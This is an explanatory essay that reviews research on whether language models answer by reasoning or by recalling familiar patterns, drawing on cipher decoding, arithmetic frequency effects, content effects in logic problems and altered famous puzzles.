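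| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 39,000 | 7 | 12 | 34 | 29 |
| 65,000 | 4 | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| 143,000 (end) | 9 | 13 | 66 | 76 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a marked change after 65,000 steps, when the correlation between frequency and accuracy appears in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in their figures, since both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points by 39,000 steps.

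Models with under a billion parameters rarely got the sums right at any frequency, which limited how wide the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers could be. Their smaller gaps therefore don't show that they depend less on familiar numbers. On trivia questions, accuracy also rose with the number of training passages that mentioned all the main people, places and things in a question and its answer, but mostly in the larger models.

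Training the models identically doesn't remove the problem of difficulty either. If a model learns to multiply by 10 before it learns to multiply by 83, the gap between the two tasks will widen during training whether the cause is frequency or ease.

### Do the model's probabilities follow the counts?

Accuracy can rise with frequency because a model repeats associations in proportion to how often it met them, or because more practice taught it a more general skill. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to tell these apart by looking at the probabilities that a model gives to phrases. They paired phrases from a question with phrases of similar meaning from its answer, such as a French phrase and its English translation, and searched the Pile for documents containing both. The counts give a simple prediction:

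P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / documents with the question phrase

They then checked whether Pythia models ranked the phrases in the same order as this formula, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions, was weaker for a broad exam of school and professional subjects, and was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. Yet performance had risen with the counts on all four tasks, at least in the larger models. In translation, the larger models also wrote more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training text. So translation performance rose with frequency, but there was no clear sign that the models were reproducing frequencies.

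Difficulty is a confound here too. The translation results compare six languages, from Hungarian, with the fewest matching phrases, to French, with the most, but Hungarian is also much less like English than French is. In mathematics, the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues had to measure how closely the models' working resembled a reference solution. The lack of a significant correlation in such weak models is little evidence of how a competent one would behave.

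### Keeping the questions and changing the training text

If two models answer the same questions after training on different text, the questions cannot be harder for one model than for the other except because of what it learned. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used this design. Earlier work, such as Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, had linked models' performance to how popular the words of a test item are, but it used finished models that differed in many ways besides their text. Kim and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on four collections of web text, using the same recipe. They measured how well each collection's vocabulary matched a test:

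mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the training text. The mismatch is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the training text. For the largest models, trained on three of the collections, lower mismatch was associated with higher accuracy on all eight tests plotted.

One of these tests was SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The collection with the best match gave the highest accuracy, and an educational collection with the worst match gave the lowest. Copied questions probably don't explain this, because at most 0.01% of the test's items shared a run of 13 words with the sampled documents. But the collections also differ in genre and quality, and with only three of them, the rankings by match and by accuracy could easily agree by chance.

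Kim and colleagues took a single collection, kept the documents that best matched seven target tests, and trained new models on the same amount of text as before. Accuracy on the target tests rose as the match improved. In one comparison it rose from 59.1% to 61.9%, while accuracy on four other tests barely changed. This is causal evidence that the choice of text matters, but the effect need not come from the words alone, because a document that uses a test's words probably covers its topics too. SocialIQA was among the four other tests, so the evidence on social questions is still correlational.

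The measure also failed to predict which collection would be best for arithmetic or grammar, even though Razeghi and colleagues had found their widest gaps in arithmetic. Counting all the words in a test can miss an effect that counting only the relevant words would reveal.

### Why a shift of 13 is a good test

Frequency and ease usually go together, so the most informative case is a common task that is hard. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found one in the shift ciphers from McCoy's earlier work. A shift of 13, the most common in web text, also takes the most steps to decode, because someone who can count in either direction never needs more than 13. To undo a shift of 25, for example, one can move each letter forward one place instead of back 25. The number of steps for a shift of n is therefore

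min(n, 26 − n)

which rises from 1 to 13 and then falls back to 1. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common too, but they are also easy, so high accuracy on them could have either cause.

Prabhakar and colleagues set out four accounts of what a model might be doing when it writes a chain of thought, each with its own prediction for accuracy.

| Account | What the model does | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
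| Symbolic reasoning | Applies the exact rule to every letter | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy reasoning | Applies the rule, but each small step can go wrong | Falls as the number of steps rises, so lowest at 13 if the model counts in both directions |
| Memorisation | Handles only the ciphers it met in training | Far higher at 13 than at other shifts |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Chooses the most probable output given the message | Higher for common words than for nonsense at the same shift |

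The curve for noisy reasoning can be steep, as an invented example shows. If each step along the alphabet has an independent 1% chance of error, a seven-letter word comes out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1, but only 40% of the time at a shift of 13, which takes 91 steps. At a shift of 25, which is the same as one step backward, accuracy returns to 93%. A model that reasoned this way would do worst at a shift of 13, where a memorising model does best.

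The accounts can all be partly true. A model could work through the letters with occasional errors, benefit from familiarity with a cipher, and favor real words throughout.

### The cipher experiment

The messages were seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into exactly two tokens, so differences in tokenisation could not affect the results. Prabhakar and colleagues sorted the strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned them as the next word after "The word is". The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, or 12,500 messages per prompt.

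Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its average rose to 32%. Accuracy generally fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable.

This looks like a mixture of noisy reasoning, memorisation and a preference for probable words. To test for each influence while allowing for the others, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors change the odds of a correct answer:

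correct ~ input probability + output probability + shift frequency + shift + min(shift, 26 − shift)

Every term except input probability was significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Shift frequency therefore predicts accuracy even after the regression accounts for the number of steps. But p-values this small are easy to get from thousands of messages, and they don't measure the size of an effect. The frequency estimate also depends heavily on a single shift, 13, which is the only one that is both common and hard.

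Some of the jump in accuracy at a shift of 13 could come from the cipher's symmetry instead of its popularity. When GPT-4 decoded shifts of 20 to 23, its wrong letters often came from moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. At a shift of 13, this mistake would not change the answer, because moving 13 places forward or back lands on the same letter.

### Right answers from wrong steps

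The chains of thought help to settle this, because they show where GPT-4's advantage at 13 came from. In this prompt, each step gives one letter and the final answer should be those letters joined together. But GPT-4 did not always join them faithfully. If its steps gave S, T, A, Z, for instance, it might still answer "stay". Prabhakar and colleagues compared steps and answers for 100 messages of each kind:

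| Words | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For probable words, GPT-4 gave more correct final answers at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4 (70 of 100 messages, compared with 53), even though its steps were worse. It got the whole chain right in 16 messages at 13 and 26 at 4, as we would expect if its reasoning were noisy, because a shift of 13 takes more steps. It reached the right answer from wrong steps in 55 messages at 13 and 34 at 4, which is 65% and 46% of the messages with wrong steps.

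Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to the answer at a shift of 13. It could use the letters it had just written in its chain of thought, or it could decode the message directly because it had learned that cipher. At a shift of 4, it may have had only the first route. The direct route would be script recall, operating alongside a chain of thought that appears to derive the answer.

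The counts allow another explanation, because they treat a chain with one wrong letter the same as a chain with seven. If GPT-4's wrong chains at a shift of 13 were closer to the correct word, they would have been easier to repair, and GPT-4 would not have needed a separate route to the answer. Probability clearly helped with the repairs. At a shift of 4, wrong steps led to a right answer for 34 probable words but only one improbable word, and right steps led to a wrong answer twice as often when the word was improbable.

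GPT-4 used the steps it had written. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about its level without a chain of thought. Many of its answers were then words loosely connected with codes and computers, such as "encryption" and "Instagram". Putting errors into the worked example made little difference, so GPT-4 seems to have learned the format of the steps from it more than the method.

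### The same task in numbers

GPT-4 might have failed because it couldn't do the calculation. To check, Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and kept the rest of the task the same. A message became a sequence such as "5, 6, 13, 11", and for a shift of 13, the model had to subtract 13 from each number, wrapping around at 26. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift.

So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires but failed to apply it reliably to letters. Converting between letters and positions was part of the difficulty, since accuracy improved when the prompt listed the position of every letter. Even then, accuracy was highest at a shift of 13. The numerical version may also have been much easier because a sequence of numbers has no similar, familiar word that GPT-4 could produce by mistake. The result rules out both a simple account in which GPT-4 only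 memorised ciphers and one in which it reasoned symbolically whenever it could.

Later models make fewer errors on the cipher task. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) gave it to 18 models with a brief instruction to think step by step. Averaged over all 25 shifts, GPT-4o decoded 80% of the messages, and the reasoning model o3-mini decoded 94% to 98%, depending on its effort setting. Scores this high could hide a gradient, as some of o1's did, and Chen and colleagues used only the most probable words, which are the least likely to expose a weakness. The cipher experiment remains good evidence about the models of 2024, but nobody appears to have tested a current model on the improbable words.

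### What is the frequency of a social situation?

Ciphers suit this kind of study because each has an identifying number and steps that can be counted. Prabhakar and colleagues note that these factors are hard to separate in most other tasks. Razeghi and colleagues had likewise expected that it would be hard to choose which terms to count for commonsense reasoning. A story about what people believe has no obvious identifier like "shift 13", so a researcher has to decide what counts as another instance of the same situation.

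The simplest way to measure frequency is to count how often words such as "box", "basket" and "thinks" occur, as Kim and colleagues did for whole tests. Word counts can't be used to detect whether a model has a script for the false-belief story about Sean's book, because the true-belief story uses nearly the same words and so comes out almost equally common.

A story template is a more specific unit, such as a story in which someone puts an object in one place, leaves, and comes back after another person has moved it. Counting templates means recognising the same sequence of events with different names, objects and wording. Some existing tools do part of this. The method of Wang and colleagues finds related phrases anywhere in a document, so it could link "left the room" with a search in the wrong place several paragraphs later. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks references to the same person or thing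 even when the wording differs. It found 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in a training text of 3.6 billion tokens, and only 115 million of those mentions were hyperlinks. Such a tool could establish that "he" is still Sean, but not that he has missed something.

The broadest unit is the plot. In the story of Sean's book, a person acts on a false belief. So does Romeo when he thinks Juliet is dead, though the play shares neither vocabulary nor template with the false-belief task. The task's template may be rare outside psychology and its popularisations, but its plot is common in comedy, tragedy and crime fiction. A study could therefore classify the same test item as rare or common depending on the unit it counts, and find a frequency gradient with one unit but not the other.

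The definition of a script does not determine which unit to count, because a model might store patterns at any of these levels. Researchers can choose the unit whose count best predicts the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind and found that, on trivia and exam questions, counts of related phrase pairs predicted the model's probabilities at least as well as counts of the longest matching word sequences. A researcher who tries enough units will eventually find one that fits by chance, so the choice needs to be checked on new items.

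Difficulty is just as hard to define for stories. One can count characters, moves or levels of belief, but there is no agreed formula like min(n, 26 − n). A partial solution is to look for a social task like the shift of 13, where the familiar version is at least as hard as the unfamiliar one. The false-belief task may qualify, because it requires keeping track of both where the book is and where Sean thinks it is, while in the true-belief control these are the same place. If a model did better on the false-belief story than on the control, lower difficulty would be a poor explanation.

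### Substitutes for a count

Researchers have apparently counted numbers, names and words in full training texts, but not social situations. They have several substitutes, but none measures quite the same thing as a count of situations.

Corpus counts are the most direct measure of frequency, and they are becoming easier to obtain. *The COUNT* (2026) released counts of word sequences for all of Dolma 3, the pretraining text of the open OLMo 3 models. Researchers still have to choose the right sequences to count, and the counts miss any version of a plot told in other words. Counts are also unavailable for the most capable commercial models because their training text is private. Prabhakar and colleagues had to assume that the ciphers in GPT-4's training text were distributed as they are in a public sample of the web.

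A model's own probabilities can be used to estimate frequency without access to the training text. Prabhakar and colleagues ranked words by their probability under GPT-2, which works reasonably well for single words. The probability of a whole story, however, also depends on its length, its style and the rarity of the names in it. A passage can also be predictable because its earlier sentences make the rest easy to infer, even if such stories are rare. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' probabilities with counts from their own training text, but only for sequences of at most five words, far shorter than any plot.

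Researchers can also ask the model whether it recognises a scenario. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) is the nearest test of this. It asked two OLMo 3 models which of two people, places, organisations, artworks or products was more popular, and compared the resulting rankings with how often each was mentioned in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. The correlation was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. However, the sample consisted of the rarest and the most common names, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the rare names alone, the correlation was only about 0.3.

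That is a serious weakness for studying scripts, because researchers most need to know the frequency of the unfamiliar versions. Mozafari and colleagues also asked about named things and left events and topics for future work. A model might identify a famous test by name but not by its plot in a new setting, or its answers might follow a pattern that it cannot report. If it labels a story as familiar, it may have inferred the resemblance while processing the question.

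Changing the training text avoids estimating its natural frequencies and can show cause and effect. In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training from saved copies of their models, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models then made fewer stereotyped links between occupations and pronouns, and the largest one tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. Since the rest of the text was unchanged, the altered pronouns must have caused the difference. Other researchers have used the same approach to study deception, by adding documents about how AI systems behave.

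Replacing a pronoun changes very little else in a text, but adding a document about a social situation also adds vocabulary, facts and often an explicit judgement about what someone should do. A model that improves after training on a thousand false-belief stories may have strengthened a script, learned to track what characters see, or picked up the answers. Withheld items, which are test questions with no matching documents in the added text, can at least show whether the change extends beyond the situations in that text. Retraining is expensive, so these experiments tend to use smaller models than the ones whose behaviour people most want to explain.

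## Would a system that reasons also do better on common cases?

Suppose researchers have counted the right thing, matched two versions of a task for difficulty, and found that a model does better on the common one. To conclude that the model recalls scripts, they need a further argument, and its weakest premise is that a system that reasons would do equally well on both versions.

### The argument from a gradient to recall

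The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model does better on a common version of a task than on a rare version that is equally difficult.
2. Script recall would produce this difference, because a model is more likely to have a script for a pattern that it has met often.
3. Inference would not produce it, because the same procedure works equally well on both versions.
4. So the model gets at least some of its answers to the common version by script recall.

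Premise 2 is well supported for exact text. *Memory Dial* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models recalled frequent or duplicated text more reliably than rare text, and larger models did so to a greater extent. Extending this finding to scripts requires a mild assumption, because a script is looser than a remembered passage. Schank also thought that scripts form through repetition.

Premise 3 is more doubtful. McCoy and colleagues made a similar assumption about a person decoding ciphers. Razeghi and colleagues applied it to models when they wrote that better performance on common numbers raised questions about how much the models were actually reasoning.

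How much a gradient should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

P(gradient | recall) / P(gradient | inference)

A gradient is weak evidence of recall if systems that reason would often show one too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of recalling systems and 80% of reasoning systems would show a gradient. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and a researcher who began at 50% confidence in recall should end at 54%. A single clear gradient would settle the matter only if reasoning systems never showed one. There are at least three reasons to think they often would.

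### Practice can produce the same gradient

A model might learn a general skill but learn it better where it has more examples. Its answers would then change with the details of each problem, as inference requires, but it would make more mistakes on versions it had seen less often in training.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of task frequency in this way, but for the effect of input probability they suggest something closer to recall. GPT-4 encoded ordinary sentences into rot-13 better than odd ones, so it may have memorised the enciphered forms of particular words without learning the rule systematically. They therefore propose different mechanisms for two effects that look alike in a table of scores.

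McCoy and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how hard the mechanisms are to separate. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but mentioned temperature in only some of the prompts. To make memorised answers unlikely, they used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of web text. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned temperature. The familiar context may have made it easier for the models to use a general ability to apply the formula, or they may have memorised so many temperature pairs that even rare ones were included. The researchers could not rule out memorisation. Adding a vague sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped, although it told the models nothing new, so part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with temperature.

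Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a model can do better on common strings without having copied them. They trained models on strings of symbols from artificial languages. In one language, each choice in the grammar has one option that comes up 95% of the time and another that comes up 5%, so some strings are far more common than others. The researchers then left some strings out of the training data and measured how well the model predicted them. It still predicted the common ones better, because it had learned the rules behind them from other strings. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a model can similarly count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored that exact sequence.

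This is good evidence that a gradient need not come from verbatim memorisation. It is weaker evidence against script recall, because an option that a grammar produces 95% of the time is a usual pattern, and a model that always predicted the usual option would also do better on common strings.

### An illustration with two invented models

Some arithmetic shows how closely practice can imitate recall. Imagine a recall model that has a script for a share r of the questions and answers those correctly. It works through the remaining questions in n steps, and gets each step right with probability q:

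accuracy = r + (1 − r)qⁿ

Let q be 0.9 for every question, and let r be 0.8 for common cases and 0.1 for rare ones. This model reasons equally well about both kinds, and the whole gradient comes from recall.

A hypothetical practice model recalls nothing. It gets each step right with probability p, so its accuracy on a question with n steps is pⁿ. Practice has made it better at the steps in common cases, where p is about 0.981, than in rare ones, where p is about 0.910. With these values, the two models are equally accurate on two-step questions.

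| Steps | Recall model, common | Recall model, rare | Practice model, common | Practice model, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 49% | 86% | 47% |
| 20 | 82% | 21% | 68% | 15% |
| 40 | 80% | 11% | 46% | 2% |

At eight steps, the models differ by three points on common cases and about two on rare ones. With 100 questions of each kind, chance alone would typically move the scores by three to five points, which is too much to tell the models apart. The difference becomes clear only on very long problems, where the recall model's accuracy on common cases levels off near 80%, the share of questions it has a script for, while the practice model's accuracy keeps falling.

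Questions about social situations rarely take close to 40 steps. In the story about Sean's book, a reader has to work out where Sean put the book, whether he saw Anna move it, and so where he thinks it is. On questions this short, a model that recalls most of its answers and a model that recalls none could have the same scores on both common and rare stories.

The illustration assumes that errors are independent, though a model may notice and correct a mistake. It also assumes that recall works equally well at any length, but a story with 40 relevant events is unlikely to resemble anything familiar. Both simplifications probably make the two models easier to tell apart than real systems would be.

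### A good reasoner sometimes favours the common answer

When the evidence is uncertain, a sound reasoner should take the prior into account, which means favoring common answers to some degree. The Bayesian account of next-word prediction treats this tendency as a source of error.

Suppose that the owner misses the move in 90% of all stories about moved objects, and that a hurried reader gets this detail wrong one time in five. The reader comes away with the impression that Sean saw the move. The two possibilities compare as follows:

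- Sean saw it, and the reader is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- Sean missed it, and the reader is mistaken: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

It is still more than twice as likely that Sean missed the move, so the best answer is the old place. A reader who always weighs the prior in this way will be right about 90% of stories, compared with 80% for a reader who trusts every impression. But the more accurate reader will get every true-belief story wrong, exactly as a model reciting the usual plot would.

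People make similar corrections. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They think people would probably also correct "a bridge of their owl" when decoding a cipher.

This defence of the model works only if the model reads details unreliably. If the reader got the detail wrong one time in a hundred, the same calculation would put the chance that Sean saw the move at about 92%, and the best answer would be the new place. A short story usually states plainly who was in the room. A model that is still uncertain after reading it may be answering reasonably given that uncertainty, but it has failed to use the text.

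Other results also cast doubt on whether models weigh probabilities soundly in general. Ku and colleagues describe tests of whether GPT-4's estimates follow rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke such rules, as people's do. When choosing between gambles, models that wrote a chain of thought chose almost perfectly, but without one they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

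### People also reason better about familiar things

Psychologists have known for decades that what a logical problem is about affects how well people solve it. They call this a content effect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid, since the essay-writers might all be non-students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logic is identical. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

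The psychologist Peter Wason devised a card problem that shows the effect even more clearly. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Of the first 128 students who tried the problem, five got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16.

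Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of both kinds, along with an easier task about which of two things is bigger, and gave them to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5. On the easy task, people and models were highly accurate, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On the arguments, people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. On the card problem, every model did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. People scored no better than chance on the card problem overall. Only the slowest 15% beat chance, and only with realistic rules.

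Lampinen and colleagues object to Razeghi and colleagues' inference because, in their view, it assumes that real reasoning manipulates symbols without regard to meaning, a standard that people don't meet. They suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content in both people and models.

Their data on the arguments show why a gradient alone is a poor guide to whether a model is reasoning. The test varied both whether a conclusion was believable and whether it followed from the premises, so it could measure sensitivity to each separately. All the models had the gradient, but only GPT-3.5 and Google's larger PaLM 2 models gave much sign of inference. They were biased towards believable conclusions but also responded to the logic. DeepMind's Chinchilla and a smaller PaLM 2 model tended to call a believable conclusion valid whether or not it followed.

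#### Were the people reasoning?

The comparison with people would not help if people solved familiar problems by recall, and psychologists disputed whether they do so on the card problem. One theory held that people get the drinking rule right because it reminds them of particular cases. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people learn general rules for recurring kinds of situation, such as needing permission to do something. They called these sets of rules pragmatic reasoning schemas, and Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) describe them as tied to a recurring class of goals.

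Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, by a student of Cheng's, describes the experiments behind the theory. In 1985, Cheng and Holyoak had people in the United States and Hong Kong play officials enforcing a rule. One rule required that the form of anyone entering the country include the word "cholera". About 60% of people chose the right forms to check when given no reason for the rule, compared with about 90% when told that the form listed inoculations and that the rule protected travellers from disease. The explanation told them what kind of rule it was without giving them any experience of it.

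A second experiment removed nearly all the content from the rule. People had to check that anyone who takes "action A" first satisfies "precondition P", and 61% chose the right cards. Only 19% did with an arbitrary rule of the same logical form about letters and numbers. Nobody could have remembered a case of someone taking action A, so memories of specific cases are a poor explanation for the difference. People seem to have learned a method from everyday permissions that they could apply to a new one.

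A schema is similar to a script, but applying this one counts as inference by the definition used here, because the choice of cards depends on who has done what. Premise 3 is therefore false for people, because experience with a kind of situation can improve their inferences about it. This doesn't show that models improve in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models might have developed content effects because these effects make believable text easier to predict, or might have copied human mistakes from the training text. If they copied the mistakes, their resemblance to people is weak evidence of how they reason.

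Two other differences weaken the comparison. The studies of content effects varied how believable or realistic a problem was, but did not count how often similar problems appear in text. McCoy and colleagues also expect people to be less sensitive to frequency than models are, because people are better at applying one abstract method to every version of a task. This is a conjecture, since they had not tested people on the same ciphers and word puzzles.

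#### Content effects in newer models

Researchers have since found content effects in more kinds of problem. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites research that extended them to a range of inference rules in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". But the effects have become very small in the strongest models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 short arguments and calculated

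bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

The average bias was about 11 percentage points, but it reached 46.9 in the weaker models and was below 2 in the strongest. Half the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and the calculation grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones, so the figures partly reflect how models treat nonsense words. Still, more accurate models tended to have less bias.

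Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry out this kind of argument. According to the summary in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that models learn reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content, but that these are entangled with world knowledge. If so, a model could perform a real inference and still do it better when the conclusion is true.

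### Patterns that discriminate better

Scores on common and rare cases could be explained by practice, sound use of a prior or script recall. Other measurements can rule out some of these explanations, but none rules out every alternative to recall.

#### Accuracy that does not fall with added steps

In the illustration, accuracy on common cases levelled off for the recall model but not for the practice model. Prabhakar and colleagues used the same logic to look for noisy reasoning and memorisation in their cipher experiment. Even a well-practised model will lose accuracy as problems grow longer if it works through the steps with a fixed chance of error at each one, so a model whose accuracy stays level is not working this way.

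A system that reasons might do better on a common case because it has a shorter method for it. Someone who has learned that A pairs with N, B with O and so on can decode rot-13 by looking up each letter, without counting 13 places. GPT-4 may do something similar when it writes out its steps. At a shift of 4, which takes 28 steps for seven letters, it got every letter right in 26 of 100 probable words. At the same rate of error per step, it should have got about one word in 100 right at a shift of 13, which takes 91 steps, but it got 16. A memorised table of letters would explain this, and using one would still count as inference, because changing a letter of the message would change the answer. The calculation is rough, since GPT-4's errors were not independent and counting in the wrong direction does no harm at a shift of 13.

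#### Capture errors instead of scattered errors

A model makes a capture error when it answers the familiar version of a problem instead of the changed version it was given. Imagine that Sean's story has four containers and he watches the move. A model that has lost track should name each of the three wrong containers about equally often, while a model following the usual plot should name the original container almost every time. Some models do make capture errors on altered puzzles. If a model's wrong answers are strongly concentrated on the familiar one, random slips are not the main cause.

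The errors are evidence of recall only if they match the answer to a familiar problem, not just each other. Among Wason's students, 46% chose A and 4, and another 33% chose A alone. These errors are highly systematic, but they don't come from a better-known card problem with those answers.

A careful reader with a strong prior and a poor grasp of the details would also be expected to make capture errors. Repeating the crucial detail can distinguish this reader from one who recalls a script. If the story indicates twice that Sean saw the move, and the reader has an independent one-in-five chance of misreading each statement, the comparison becomes 0.064 for "saw it" against 0.036 for "missed it", so a sound reasoner should now answer with the new place. A model that keeps naming the old place, however often and plainly the story contradicts it, is not weighing the evidence soundly.

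#### Behaviour that ignores a changed incentive

A game or negotiation may have no single right answer, but a researcher can change the payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did. If the model makes the same choice after the change has made it a bad one, it did not derive that choice from the payoffs. Lack of practice would be a poor explanation, because an unpractised player should make varied mistakes rather than settle on the well-known result.

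A fixed preference is harder to exclude. A person who believes in fairness might share money equally whatever the rules, and post-training could give a model a similar tendency. One check is to ask the model which choice would earn the most. If it answers correctly and then chooses something else, it was able to make the inference but did not act on it. Another check is to keep the payoffs and change the setting. A general preference for fairness should also appear in an unfamiliar setting, whereas a script for one famous game should not.

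#### Recovery when the familiar wording goes

Unfamiliar wording usually makes a problem harder. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the prompt used digits, and 17% of the time when it spelled them out in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". People show a similar effect. In one study, bilingual people solved mathematical problems better in the language in which they had learned to solve them than in their other language. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore weak evidence of script recall.

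An improvement is much more informative. Suppose a model fails an altered version of a famous puzzle, then solves it once a researcher has replaced the names, setting and phrasing but kept the logic. The model could make the inference, so something about the familiar wording must have caused the failure. Ku and colleagues call this the distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A prior that depends on the wording would produce the same improvement, so this test works best alongside one that repeats the crucial detail.

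*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses paraphrases and small changes of meaning to investigate why models sometimes solve mathematical problems without writing any steps. A model may repeat a memorised answer after the meaning changes but not after a paraphrase, whereas it can keep using a script after either change.

#### Training effects confined to matching items

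Researchers can also add documents about a situation to the training text and see which test questions the model then answers better. Ghosh and colleagues developed a measure along these lines for single strings. They compare a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the string, with the lowest loss that a model reaches when the string is missing from its training data:

memorisation = (lowest loss without the string − loss with it) / lowest loss without it

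The score is above zero only when training on the string itself gives an advantage that training on the rest of the language cannot. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, a common string qualified after 6 rounds of training, a less common one after 10 and a rare one after 12. By their own score, however, the model began to memorise the rare string first and the common one last, because it could already predict the common string well from the rules.

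The equivalent test for scripts is to compare the model's performance on questions that match the added documents with its performance on withheld questions. If the model improves only on the matching questions, it has not gained a general skill. It may have learned a script or picked up facts that those questions require. If it also improves on the withheld questions, the documents could have taught it either a skill or a script broad enough to cover both sets.

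### Why a missing gradient does not prove inference

The recall model in the illustration can also explain why a gradient might fail to appear. Subtracting its accuracy on rare cases from its accuracy on common ones gives

gap = (r for common cases − r for rare cases) × (1 − qⁿ)

The gap shrinks to zero if either factor does. With q at 0.9 and two steps, the gap is 13 percentage points. If q rises to 0.999, the gap falls to about a tenth of a point, although the model still recalls 80% of its answers to common questions. A model that can work out almost every answer gains almost no accuracy from recall, so we can't tell from its scores whether it used recall.

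When models make few mistakes, a test of accuracy can miss the effect of content. On the easy task in Lampinen and colleagues' study, content had no detectable effect on accuracy, but models were generally more confident when the right answer agreed with common knowledge. The researchers measured confidence by how much more probable the model's chosen answer was than the next one. The tiny biases in Poddar and colleagues' strongest models may mean that these models ignore content, or only that they make too few errors for its effect to show.

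The other factor is zero when r is the same for both versions. This could happen if post-training included many examples of a version that is rare on the web, or if the model's script is broader than the unit the researchers counted. Suppose they compare Sean's story, which uses a box and a basket, with one in which a colleague moves a botanist's seeds from one freezer to another. The second setting is far rarer, but a script in which someone misses a change and looks in the old place would fit both. A model with that script could score 100% on each and show no gradient, but it would still give the wrong answer if the botanist watched the colleague move the seeds.

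## What do models do when a familiar puzzle is changed?

Famous puzzles are useful for finding capture errors because a model's training data probably includes both the puzzle and its solution many times. Researchers change a premise so that the puzzle becomes trivial or has a new answer, then check whether the model still gives the original answer.

One famous puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot. Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach zero, so those two must start out equal or a multiple of 3 apart, but the starting counts are 2, 2 and 4 apart.

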